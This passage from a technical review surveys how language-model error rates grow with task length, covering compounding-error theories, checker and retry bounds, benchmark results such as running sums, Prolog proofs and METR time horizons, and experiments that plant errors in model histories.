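Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise that $k$ grows more slowly than $n$ and may stop growing. Their main evidence is that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. But a fixed share of 9% belongs in the top row, where decay is still exponential, though about eleven times slower. They also cite a system that compresses context by 99% with little loss of accuracy, and they take this to mean that $k$ is effectively bounded. But keeping 1% of tokens is also a fixed proportion, so $k$ would still grow in proportion to $n$.

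Majority voting over several answers raised accuracy by 17.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They also argue that this gain would be impossible if errors compounded uniformly. But voting can improve accuracy even when each attempt fails independently at a constant rate, provided the wrong answers differ from one another.

Errors on ordinary tokens also reduce reliability. If one in 10,000 of these tokens is wrong, the bottom row of the table drops from 40% to 15% at 10,000 tokens. Reliability becomes independent of length only if the expected number of errors on ordinary tokens stays bounded as well. Testing the theory would require counting key tokens and measuring both error rates on the same tasks at several lengths. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has done this yet.

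Even if the theory holds for prose, it gives little reason for optimism about simulated execution. When each line of a program needs the value produced by the line before it, the number of key tokens grows with the number of steps, so the formula reduces to a constant error rate per step.

### Snowball errors and the accuracy cliff

*Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (Gan, Liao and Liu, 2025) uses information theory to model how errors accumulate. It assumes a hidden thought behind each written step and measures how much of that thought the text fails to convey. The sum of these losses is the "snowball error". Fano's inequality, a standard result linking uncertainty to mistakes, then gives a lower bound on the chance of error at step $l$. The bound depends on the average loss over the previous steps.

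Much of the conclusion comes from the assumptions. If every step loses the same amount, the total loss grows but the average loss doesn't, and the bound stays flat. The bound rises only if later steps lose more. Gan and colleagues ensure this by assuming that thought and text share less information as the chain goes on. Partly for convenience, they then set the chance that step $l$ is correct to $\lambda\exp(-l)$, capped at 1. If this formula gives step 10 a probability of exactly 1, step 11 succeeds 37% of the time, step 12 14% and step 13 5%. GPT-4o's accuracy on the puzzles fell far more gradually. Gan and colleagues say that their later results also hold under a more general formula.

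Their test used GSM8K answers from three models. Estimated shared information per token and answer quality both fell as answers got longer. But harder questions tend to need longer answers, so the main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. They also report a breakdown by difficulty.

Wan and colleagues derive a related ceiling for answers produced in a single pass. If a question requires $\beta$ bits of information and the output can carry $C$ bits, accuracy can't exceed roughly $(C+1)/\beta$ once $\beta$ is greater than $C+1$. They call this an "accuracy cliff". The ceiling is of little use for program tracing, because they define $\beta$ as the uncertainty about the answer that remains given the question and its context. When the context contains a deterministic program and its input, that uncertainty is zero, however long the program runs.

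### How a checker changes the horizon

Suppose a check after every step catches and correctly repairs a share $c$ of errors. The step error rate then falls from $e$ to $e(1-c)$. With illustrative values of $e = 0.01$ and $c = 0.87$, it falls to 0.0013, and the 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to about 533.

The share $c$ counts errors that are both detected and repaired. In the repair trial by Abdollahi and colleagues, about 58% of repairs worked when people had already located the errors. Combining that repair rate with a detector that has 87% recall gives a $c$ of only about 0.5 and a horizon of about 140 steps.

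Correlated misses weaken the result further. If two independent checks each miss 13% of errors, together they miss 1.7%, which gives a horizon of about 4,100 steps. If both miss the same errors, the second check adds nothing and the horizon stays at 533. Shared misses are a particular risk when a model checks its own work, since a model that misunderstands a Python function may misunderstand it again as the checker. Recall measured on randomly planted errors could then overstate recall on the errors the model actually makes.

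False alarms can also introduce errors. Suppose the checker with 87% recall also flags 5% of correct steps. If 10% of the needless repairs turn a correct value into a wrong one, the horizon falls from 533 steps to about 111. If more than roughly 18% do, the checker adds more errors than it removes.

Redoing a flagged step from the last accepted state is safer than editing it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse a procedure that accepts the first attempt to pass the check and stops the whole task if $R$ attempts in a row fail. Let $\rho$ now be the largest chance that the check rejects an attempt, and $\alpha$ the largest chance that an accepted result is wrong. The probability of completing $N$ steps correctly is at least

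$$\left[(1-\rho^R)(1-\alpha)\right]^N .$$

Allowing more attempts per step makes the task less likely to stop early but doesn't reduce $\alpha$. For the checker with 5% false alarms, $\rho$ is 5.8% and $\alpha$ is about 0.14%. With one attempt per step, every alarm ends the task, so the horizon is 11 steps. It rises to about 440 steps with three attempts and about 500 with unlimited attempts.

This calculation assumes that each new attempt is independent of the rejected ones. If the model makes the same mistake every time, retrying gives the checker more chances to miss it. With 87% recall on each attempt, the mistake has a 50% chance of being accepted within five tries.

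Longer chains also need a more precise checker. Under Liu, Wang and colleagues' bound, guaranteeing 95% reliability in the worst case requires $\alpha$ to be below about 0.05% for 100 steps and 0.005% for 1,000. A system that can repair errors it accepted earlier may work with a less precise checker.

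## Measured error rates as tasks get longer

Measuring how errors grow with length requires a task whose steps are equally easy throughout. Sinha and colleagues built such a task around a running sum, with steps so simple that most models almost never get the first step wrong.

### A running sum

The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between -99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter English words. In each turn, the user names one or more words, and the model looks up their values, adds them to its running total and states the new total. The user supplies the plan (which words to add) and the knowledge (their values), so the model only has to carry out the steps.

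In the first experiment, each turn had one word and the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Sinha and colleagues tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). All but the two smallest got nearly every first total right. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. If the error rate per turn were constant, it would have to be at least 4.5% to produce that result, which is hard to reconcile with near-perfect first turns. The models were much more accurate when they only had to look up values or only had to add.

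Sinha and colleagues also scored each update separately, counting it as correct if the new total followed from the model's previous total, even if that previous total was wrong. This excludes inherited errors, and accuracy still fell over successive turns. That is better evidence of a rising error rate than Guo and colleagues' number-rearranging puzzles, because the dictionary and the kind of step never change. But some runs already contain mistakes by the later turns, so the fall could be due to the length of the conversation, the earlier mistakes in it, or both.

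Models that reason before answering can handle far longer tasks. To measure this, Sinha and colleagues put all the words into a single turn and searched for the largest number of words that a model could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. The limit was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't get past six when it answered directly, but its thinking version, DeepSeek-R1, handled over 100.

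If GPT-5's error rate is constant, its result implies about one mistake in 10,000 steps and a 50% horizon of roughly 6,800 steps. But the task is to compute a sum, and the order of the additions doesn't matter. A model could add the words' values in pairs, then add the pairs, and so on, and no result would depend on more than twelve additions in a row. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the single-turn task is parallelisable in theory. All 2,176 values still have to be right, so the test measures reliability over many steps, but not necessarily over many steps that each depend on the one before.

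### Procedures with named intermediate results

Later lines of a program often need values computed much earlier. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) tested how well models handle this, using arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps. Each procedure starts from two numbers, and every step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides earlier results. The 15 models ranged from 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. Their average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones.

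Those two averages can't both come from one constant error rate. An accuracy of 63% after 5 steps corresponds to an error rate of almost 9% per step, which would leave almost no correct answers after 95. The discrepancy comes from averaging strong models with weak ones and easy operations with hard ones, not from models becoming more accurate as they went along. The correct answers at 95 steps come disproportionately from strong models on easy operations. Mistral-7B and Olmo-3-7B did badly at every length, and procedures made only of additions or only of subtractions scored about 35 points higher than those made only of multiplications or divisions.

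Multiplication also makes later steps harder than earlier ones. Results in the multiplication procedures spanned more than 190 orders of magnitude, so a single late step could require more work than the first five together. Panda and colleagues compared the size of the expected answers for correct and incorrect responses and found no consistent pattern across models. Size therefore doesn't explain the whole decline, but longer multiplication procedures also tend to involve larger numbers.

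Accuracy fell by nearly 24 points when steps could use results from up to seven steps back instead of only the latest one. Keeping track of several values is clearly harder than keeping track of one, but how much harder is uncertain. The procedures with longer look-back all mixed the four operations, while the simplest setting also included procedures with a single operation. In a separate comparison, mixing operations lowered accuracy by about 22 points. Unless the look-back comparison used only mixed procedures, part of the drop it measured comes from mixing operations.

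Many of the failures were responses with no readable final answer, which Panda and colleagues counted as wrong. The share of responses with a readable answer fell by almost 25 points between 5 and 95 steps, so missing answers can account for at most 25 of the 43 points of accuracy lost. That share fell by 61 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but by only 12 for Kimi-K2.5 and 13 for gpt-oss-120b. Accuracy for Kimi-K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b still fell by more than 55 points, so most of their additional failures were wrong answers.

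Premature answers are harder to count, because an answer near the start of the output doesn't prove that the model skipped the work. The model gpt-oss-120b often answered early without writing out the steps. Qwen3-4B also answered early by this measure, but it typically wrote every step first, answered within 100 to 200 tokens, and then kept writing at great length.

Counting the written steps is a more direct check. For Qwen3-4B, the share of responses with exactly the required number of steps was 54 percentage points lower at 95 steps than at 5, almost entirely because more responses had too few steps. This count doesn't measure whether the values are correct, so a response with all 95 steps would count as "exact" even if every result were false.

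### The accuracy cliff

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, measured whole curves of accuracy against length, which say more about the error rate than two endpoints. They gave five models from 2025 three kinds of task, with no tools:

- shifting every letter in a string one place along the alphabet
- adding two numbers with the same number of digits
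- multiplying Pauli strings, which are rows of symbols from quantum mechanics with a fixed multiplication table and one running factor that any position can change

A response counted as correct only if the entire output was correct. Accuracy fell to 50% at lengths ranging from 7 letters, for Gemini 2.5 Flash with a four-letter alphabet, to 344 digits, for Gemini 2.5 Pro doing addition.

On all 19 curves, accuracy held up at first and then dropped faster than a constant error rate allows. Hou and colleagues call this the accuracy cliff, the same term that Wan and colleagues use for a theoretical ceiling, and describe it with

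$$P(N) = \exp\left(-\beta_0\, N\, \alpha^{N-1}\right),$$

where $N$ is the length, $\beta_0$ is a basic error rate, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the rate grows with length. With $\alpha = 1$ this is the constant-rate formula. The fitted values of $\alpha$ lay between 1.003 and 1.10, which look harmless but compound: at $\alpha = 1.03$, the effective error rate is about 18 times as high for 100 letters as for one. Three other curved formulas fitted about as well, and one of them fitted best on 14 of the 19 curves. The existence of the bend is well established, but its formula isn't.

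This bend must come from a higher error rate on longer problems. Mixing easy and hard problems can't explain it, because it slows the fall in average accuracy.

Hou and colleagues attribute this to errors at one position affecting others. One of their tests gives some support. They split Pauli strings into pieces, had the model multiply each piece separately, and then had it join the results. If the error rate were constant, splitting would not help, because two halves that each succeed with probability $p^{N/2}$ both succeed with probability $p^N$. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's 50% length rose from about 80 to 136 with two pieces and to 155 with three. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash gained less because it often made mistakes when joining correct pieces. It joined three pieces correctly only 76% of the time.

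The cliff appears even though each letter in the shifting task depends only on the letter above it in the input. By the definition used for program traces, the chain length is one, however long the string, so the cliff is not evidence about dependent steps in particular. Length by itself seems to cause errors, perhaps because a model loses its place. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached only 12 letters with a four-letter alphabet but 21 with a thirteen-letter one, which would fit that explanation, since strings with few distinct letters contain more repeats. The models also had to write more than the stated lengths suggest. Each prompt contained ten problems, so a 50% length of 21 letters means about 210 letters of output.

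### Logic chains and the problem of guessing

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, November 2026) seems to contradict these results. The study tested 16 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) on chains of rules such as "If A then B" and "If B then C", with random tokens in place of A, B and C. Given that the first item was true, each model had to decide whether the last was true, false or indeterminate. At 128 steps, all seven instruction-tuned models, which answer briefly, scored 100%. Seven of the nine reasoning models scored 95% or more, and the lowest, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, scored 70%.

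In this part of the test, however, the correct answer is always "True", so a program that prints "True" without reading the prompt would also score 100%.

There is good reason to suspect that something like this happened. The instruction-tuned models could write at most 128 tokens, too few to write out 128 steps, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3 couldn't sum more than six words without written reasoning. Another part of the test adds a rule that contradicts the middle of a five-step chain and accepts only "Indeterminate" as the answer. Six of the seven instruction-tuned models scored zero on it and the seventh scored 0.3%, mostly because they still answered "True".

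This doesn't prove a bias towards "True". The prompt never explains that "Indeterminate" covers contradictions, and in classical logic any conclusion follows from contradictory premises, so "True" is a defensible answer. The models also weren't completely uniform. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, dropped to 90% when Islam and colleagues surrounded a four-step chain with 32 irrelevant rules. But the test can't distinguish perfect reasoning from a constant answer, so it gives no usable estimate of the error rate. The sample is also small, and even 20 correct answers out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy of 84%.

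Breaking one link in half of the chains would fix the problem, and Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) did something very similar in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*. Their benchmark, ProloNg, uses Prolog, a programming language in which a program is a list of facts and rules. Each program comes with one query that is provable and one that isn't, because a necessary fact has been altered. A model that always answers "provable" therefore scores 50%.

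All eight models scored near 100% at the shallowest depths, but most were close to chance beyond depth 10. GPT-5.5 did best on deep programs, scoring 67% at depth 20, which is what a model would get by solving a third of the queries and guessing the rest. Claude Opus 4.7 did about as well up to depth 12 but was near chance at depth 22. Most errors were incorrect answers of "unprovable", which models gave more often as programs got deeper. This is the opposite of the bias suspected in the other benchmark.

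A proof's depth is the length of its longest path. A proof of depth 20 has more than 20 steps because most rules along that path have side conditions that the model also has to prove. The proof needs every rule and fact in the program, and a typical program at depth 22 takes up 62,000 tokens, so the full proof probably has thousands of steps. A standard Prolog interpreter solves even the largest program in half a second.

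Al-Negheimish and colleagues also checked what the models claimed in their reasoning at depth 22. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly declared 97 of the 100 provable queries unsupported, claiming that conditions were missing when they were in the program. It correctly rejected 91 of the 100 unprovable queries, but only 11% of those responses identified the missing fact. GPT-5.5's full reasoning is private, so they used OpenAI's summaries. Of 84 correct rejections, 34 named the missing fact, 21 cited something that was provable, and the rest gave a vague explanation or none. GPT-5.5 itself did the sorting, with manual checks on 10% of the problems, so the counts are approximate. The rate of false claims is much higher than an accuracy near 50% suggests, because most of the right answers rested on wrong or missing reasons.

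### Longer reasoning and lower accuracy

Some evidence about length, such as the school-maths comparison by Gan and colleagues, comes only from comparing ordinary answers of different lengths. Harder questions also tend to get longer answers, so such comparisons can be badly misleading, because errors caused by difficulty can look like errors caused by length.

| | Short answers correct | Long answers correct |
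|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 72 of 80 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Hard questions | 6 of 20 (30%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| All questions | 78 of 100 (78%) | 51 of 100 (51%) |

Longer answers are better on both easy and hard questions, but they look much worse when the questions are pooled. A limit on output length can create the same pattern. The Qwen3.5 models in the Prolog study wrote longer reasoning for deeper proofs and often ran out of tokens before answering, even at depth 10.

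Statistical adjustment may not separate the effect of proof depth from that of program length. In ProloNg, the two are almost perfectly correlated (0.97). When Al-Negheimish and colleagues fitted a regression to the original results, it assigned nearly all of the decline to program length and almost none to depth. They then built new programs and posed queries of different depths about each one, so that depth varied while the text stayed the same. In the new results, depth and length had comparable effects. The table shows the average accuracy of four open-weight models.

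| Depth of proof | Program grows with depth | Program fixed at about 2,600 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 86% |
| 4 | 98% | 77% |
| 8 | 84% | 75% |
| 10 | 70% | 68% |

At depth 0, where the model only has to find a fact, lengthening the program lowered accuracy by 13 points. Going from depth 0 to depth 10 in the same program lowered it by another 17. The first regression had misestimated the effect of depth, even though the researchers had complete control over the problems. This mistake is much easier to make with ordinary answers sorted by length.

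*LongCoT*, a benchmark of 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic, is designed so that each step is manageable for a leading model, but a full solution can take tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning. At release, GPT 5.2 scored 9.8% and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%. Scores this low are possible even when each step is easy, since a model with 99% accuracy per step would complete a 230-step chain about 10% of the time. But the model also has to plan across many interdependent steps, so the score combines planning and execution errors. Several newer generations of models have appeared since then, so these scores are a starting point and don't describe current performance.

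### Agents and task duration

For agents, METR measures length by how long a task takes a human expert. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the agents can run code and respond to what happens. METR fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures. According to METR (2026), the task duration at which the agent succeeds with probability $p$ is

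$$H_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls with duration.

In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler description, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. Its success rate then halves with every additional $h$ minutes, where $h$ is the agent's half-life. This is the constant-error formula with minutes in place of steps. The fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is wider than this formula allows. In METR's formula, the gap corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.86, which gives a more gradual decline. For tasks four times as long as the 50% horizon, the half-life model predicts 6% success and METR's curve predicts 23%.

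GPT-5's success on METR's tasks depended mostly on which task it got, and much less on random slips along the way. Its 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. If it had an even chance on every task of roughly that length, six attempts at the same task, METR's usual number, would all succeed or all fail only 3% of the time. But on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. A longer horizon therefore probably means that a model can do more kinds of task and also makes fewer mistakes per step.

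Horizons have grown quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, which followed two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's tasks had become too easy to separate the best models. In May 2026, METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the new set includes much longer tasks, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. Faisal adds that the models still do worse than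 people on open-ended work that requires judgement.

The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. METR (2026) expanded its set to 228 tasks in January. Of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but individual horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too high or too low.

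Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor also doesn't always increase its difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models, while difficulty rises steadily with duration outside that range. A tenfold increase in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier to achieve than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

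These durations can't be converted into numbers of steps. METR notes that agents take fewer actions than people, often writing in one go what a person would build up gradually. An agent that runs its code can also notice and fix a mistake, so an early error needn't ruin the result, whereas in the running sum a single wrong total ends the error-free run.

### Why one horizon is 20 steps and another 2,000

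Horizons on Guo and colleagues' puzzles were only 19 to 31 swaps, while GPT-5 summed more than 2,000 words. Differences between models explain only part of the gap. Four models took both the single-turn running-sum test and at least one of Hou and colleagues' tests.

| Model | Words summed, 80% success | Letters shifted (13-letter alphabet), 50% success | Digits added, 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
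| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 167 | – |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 16 | 244 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 55 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 21 | 344 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks last in the first column but first in the last column. Claude 4 Sonnet's average error rate per step is about 0.05% when summing words and 4% when shifting letters, which is some 80 times higher. A model's horizon, the number of steps it can do, is therefore meaningless unless the task and conditions are also given.

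One likely cause is the amount of information the model has to keep correct. A running sum requires only the current total, while a number-rearranging puzzle requires a whole list, and any mistake in copying that list makes the state wrong. The arithmetic procedures that look back further fall in between, and accuracy on them dropped as models had to keep more past results available.

The puzzles also require the model to choose the swaps. A bad choice can make the puzzle unsolvable within the remaining steps, even if the model carries out every swap correctly. Sinha and colleagues deliberately removed this kind of planning from the running-sum task, so its much longer horizons don't contradict the short ones in the puzzles.

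How much a model can reason in writing matters at least as much as its size or age. DeepSeek-R1, which is DeepSeek-V3 with added training in written reasoning, differs from it by a factor of more than 15 on the running sum. Token limits also restrict what a reasoning model can achieve. At ten tokens per step, 2,176 steps take more than 20,000 tokens, so the puzzle study's limit of 8,192 visible tokens would cut such a run off around step 800. A lack of written reasoning may also explain some of Claude 4 Sonnet's poor result with letters, since Hou and colleagues describe only GPT-5 and Grok 4 as reasoning models in their setup.

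Newer models generally stay accurate on longer tasks, but these studies don't allow a clean estimate of the improvement. The running-sum results come from 2025, most of Panda and colleagues' models are small, and the Prolog study, which has the newest models, uses a much harder task. The large gap between GPT-5 and the other models in the table, all from the same year, suggests that a model's training matters more than its release date.

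The measured horizon also depends on the scoring rule. GPT-5's running-sum result requires 80% success and the puzzle horizons only 50%, so the gap between them would be even wider at the same threshold. Hou and colleagues require every letter of the output to be right, while the single-turn running sum requires one correct number. A 50% horizon is meaningless on a yes-or-no test, because guessing alone scores 50%.

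### Wrong answers and false claims

For trace checking, the most useful of these results is the turn-by-turn running sum. The model states a total after every turn, and the grader compares each one with the real value, so the test counts false claims directly. The reasoning analysis in the Prolog study also directly counts false claims about missing facts. Hou and colleagues compare a full row of stated values with the correct row, but they count an output as a single failure whether it has one false letter or fifty.

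The other measurements concern wrong answers. The single-turn running sum, the arithmetic procedures, the logic chains and *LongCoT* all grade a final result, and a response can reach the correct result through false intermediate values or miss it after a single error. A missing answer also lowers accuracy, though it adds no false claim about the result. METR's horizons are the furthest from measuring false claims, because they record only whether the agent completed the task. An agent that fails gets the same score whether it admits the failure or claims success.

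## Experiments that change the model's earlier steps

The drop in per-turn accuracy in the running-sum task could come from the length of the conversation, the earlier mistakes in it, or both. Accuracy over whole runs is even less informative, because a constant error rate per step would also make it fall as runs get longer.

Comparing error rates after wrong and correct steps isn't enough to show that mistakes cause later mistakes either. In the number-rearranging puzzles, Guo and colleagues found errors almost three times as likely after a wrong step as after a correct one, but harder puzzles would produce more mistakes throughout. The invented mixture of easy and hard tasks described earlier has step error rates of 0.1% and 1.9%. Even if mistakes don't affect later steps, the error rate in that mixture is 1.8% after a mistake and 1.0% after a correct step, because most mistakes occur in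 the hard tasks.

Editing the history keeps task difficulty from determining which runs contain mistakes. The researchers choose a turn, rewrite the model's answers before it, and leave everything else unchanged. Any systematic difference in accuracy at that turn must therefore come from the edit.

### Planted errors in the running sum

Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier totals with artificial ones in the same format and chose what share of them would be wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100. All the histories had the same number of turns, so length can't explain the differences in accuracy.

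When every earlier total in the history was correct, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. The drop was smaller in larger models, and three with 235 billion to about a trillion parameters (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2) were almost perfect at turn 100. Planting errors in the history lowered accuracy further, and more errors lowered it more. This effect, called self-conditioning, also appeared in the three largest models. Sinha and colleagues plot these accuracies without listing the figures, so the exact size of the effect is less clear than its direction.

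They found that self-conditioning increased with model size. Part of the increase may be simply because a model that is nearly perfect on a clean history has more accuracy to lose. They suggest that the cause is in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its context. Larger models are better at this, and a history full of wrong totals gives them a pattern of errors to pick up. The experiment doesn't test that explanation.

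Self-conditioning can't shorten the horizon as defined here, because a run has no earlier errors to condition on until it makes its first mistake. Something else must have caused the first mistakes in the running sum. Self-conditioning leads to more false claims after that first mistake, which matters to anyone checking a whole trace.

How much this happens in real agents is less certain. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures on three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world) resembled self-conditioning. But they did not edit the histories, and a stuck agent may repeat itself for reasons other than its earlier mistakes.

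One remedy is to delete old turns. Gemma3-12B kept going for longer when its context held only the most recent turns, and shorter windows worked better. Deleting turns both removes old errors and shortens the context, so this result doesn't show which change helped. The remedy works only because the latest total is all the model needs from earlier turns.

### Whether reasoning removes the effect

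Qwen3 models with thinking switched on didn't self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same at every planted error rate, even when all the earlier totals were wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the answer right instead of producing the most likely continuation. The setup also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may make the model treat each turn more independently. The reasoning that the researchers inspected didn't refer to earlier answers. The models presumably still used the latest total, because each new total is scored on whether it follows from the previous one. They may therefore have avoided self-conditioning by not using most of the history rather than by detecting the errors in it.

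Ordinary Gemma3 models still self-conditioned when asked to reason step by step. However, they could see their old reasoning, while the Qwen3 models couldn't. When the researchers removed the old reasoning, the Gemma3 models stopped reasoning altogether. The Qwen3 models' protection from self-conditioning could therefore come from their training or from the removal of their old reasoning.

Thinking gives much less protection when the earlier mistake is about the question the model is answering. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two failed solutions to a problem, told them to check each draft, and asked for a new solution. They used fairly hard problems that the models supplying the drafts solved only some of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two models. AIME is a mathematics competition, and this part of CRUXEval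 asks for an input that makes a short function return a given output.

| Model and test | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 65.0 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, CRUXEval | 75.8 | 54.9 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5, AIME 2024 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 |
| GPT-5, AIME 2025 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |

The AIME rows cover only 10 and 13 problems, with 16 attempts at each, but the same pattern appears in most of the other tests. Correct drafts generally raised accuracy, so the extra text isn't the main cause of the drop. Telling the model that a failed draft was wrong and shouldn't be copied didn't restore accuracy on most tests. In the Game of 24, a number puzzle whose solutions can be drawn as trees, solutions written after a failed draft were closer in structure to that draft than solutions written without one.

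These results are consistent with the running-sum experiment. A total from turn 40 is useless at turn 100, while a failed solution to the same problem looks like something to build on. A coding agent on its third attempt at a bug is closer to the case with failed solutions, so I expect old failures in its context to do some harm even if it is a thinking model, though less with the strongest models.

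Being good at a problem may not help a model much when its earlier turns contain wrong answers. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares models' accuracy on each problem with and without those wrong answers. For Gemma2-9B, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.30 with two wrong turns and almost exactly zero with ten, so after ten wrong turns its usual accuracy on a problem no longer predicted how it would do. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested on a different set of problems, the correlation was 0.52 with two wrong turns.

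Editing a step in a single chain of thought tests whether the model carries a wrong value forward. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) takes questions that a model answered correctly, alters one reasoning step, deletes everything after it, and has the model continue. The error led to a wrong answer in 27.8% of cases, and the model corrected it in 26.9%. In the other 45.3%, the model reached the right answer without pointing out the error, so a false claim stayed in the text beside a correct result. These shares depend heavily on the classification method. A simpler rule-based count puts the share of errors that led to a wrong answer at 43.0%.

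### Attention that spreads as the chain grows

Guo and colleagues offer an explanation for rising error rates that doesn't depend on earlier mistakes. Through a mechanism called attention, a language model gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much it contributes to the next one. They argue that as the chain grows, the weights spread over more text and less weight reaches the tokens that hold the current state.

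This could explain why accuracy on the running sum fell even with a clean history. Keeping track of the state seems to be the weak point in that task. Lookup and addition were each easy in isolation, but Sinha and colleagues found that models slowly got worse when they had to add given numbers to their own running total.

Entropy measures how far attention spreads. If $a_i$ is the weight on token $i$, the entropy is $-\sum a_i \log_2 a_i$. It is 0 bits when one token has all the weight and 3 bits when eight tokens share it equally. Guo and colleagues assume that the error rate at step $d$ is proportional to entropy divided by the attention on the state tokens:

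$$e(d) \propto \frac{H_0 + \beta d}{A_0 - \kappa d}.$$

Here $H_0$ and $A_0$ are the starting values, $\beta$ is the growth in entropy per step, and $\kappa$ is the loss of attention on the state tokens per step. For small $d$, the error rate grows at each step by $\beta/H_0 + \kappa/A_0$ times its starting value.

To match the error rates fitted to GPT-4o's accuracy curve, that fraction would have to be about 0.05 (0.001 divided by 0.02). The measured entropy starts at around 4.2 bits and grows by 0.023 bits per step, which gives 0.0055. By Guo and colleagues' estimate, then, entropy accounts for only about 11% of the required slope. The other 89% would have to come from declining attention on the state tokens, which they didn't measure.

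The estimate also combines figures from two models. GPT-4o's attention isn't public, and the entropy figures match those for Llama-3.3-70B. For Llama-3.1-8B, the paper gives both the fitted error rates and the entropy, which yield a share of about 16%. Entropy and accuracy are strongly correlated in five open-weight models (−0.68 to −0.74), but both change with depth, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other.

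The other tests concern a competing idea, that models can track the state but produce reasoning of the wrong length. If so, training on solutions of the ideal length should help a lot. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 such solutions, and its accuracy on puzzles deeper than 20 swaps rose by 0.9 percentage points, to 19.3%. On puzzles of up to 10 swaps, it rose by 6.2 points. Prompts that encouraged longer reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 0.8 points across the twelve models.

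These small gains count against the idea about length, but they don't show that attention is the cause. The researchers acknowledge that training one small model on 5,000 examples may not be enough. A model with a constant error rate wouldn't benefit from longer reasoning either. When the researchers told the models exactly how many swaps the best solution needed, accuracy rose by 5.7 points on average, above the 5-point threshold they had set for the competing idea.

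Another test reduced Llama-3.3-70B's maximum context from 128,000 tokens to 8,000, and its horizon barely changed, falling from 28 swaps to 27. Its typical answer was only about 1,400 tokens long, so the lower limit would rarely have removed anything.

A version of the puzzles with planted histories would be more informative. If the researchers corrected each list the model stated before letting it continue, and the error rate still rose with position on puzzles of the same size, earlier mistakes couldn't be causing the rise.

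### How far a small error travels

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*, study the effect of edits much smaller than a planted wrong total. They treat each step's output as a vector of numbers and calculate how much a slight change in step $i$ can directly change step $t$. They measure this with the norm of a matrix of derivatives (the input Jacobian), written $\lVert J_i^{(t)}\rVert$ here. A norm of 2 means the change can double, and a norm of 0.5 means it at least halves.

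An error can also travel through the steps in between, so the total amplification adds up all the routes:

$$\rho_i^{(t)} = \lVert J_i^{(t)}\rVert + \sum_{k=i+1}^{t-1} \lVert J_k^{(t)}\rVert\,\rho_i^{(k)}.$$

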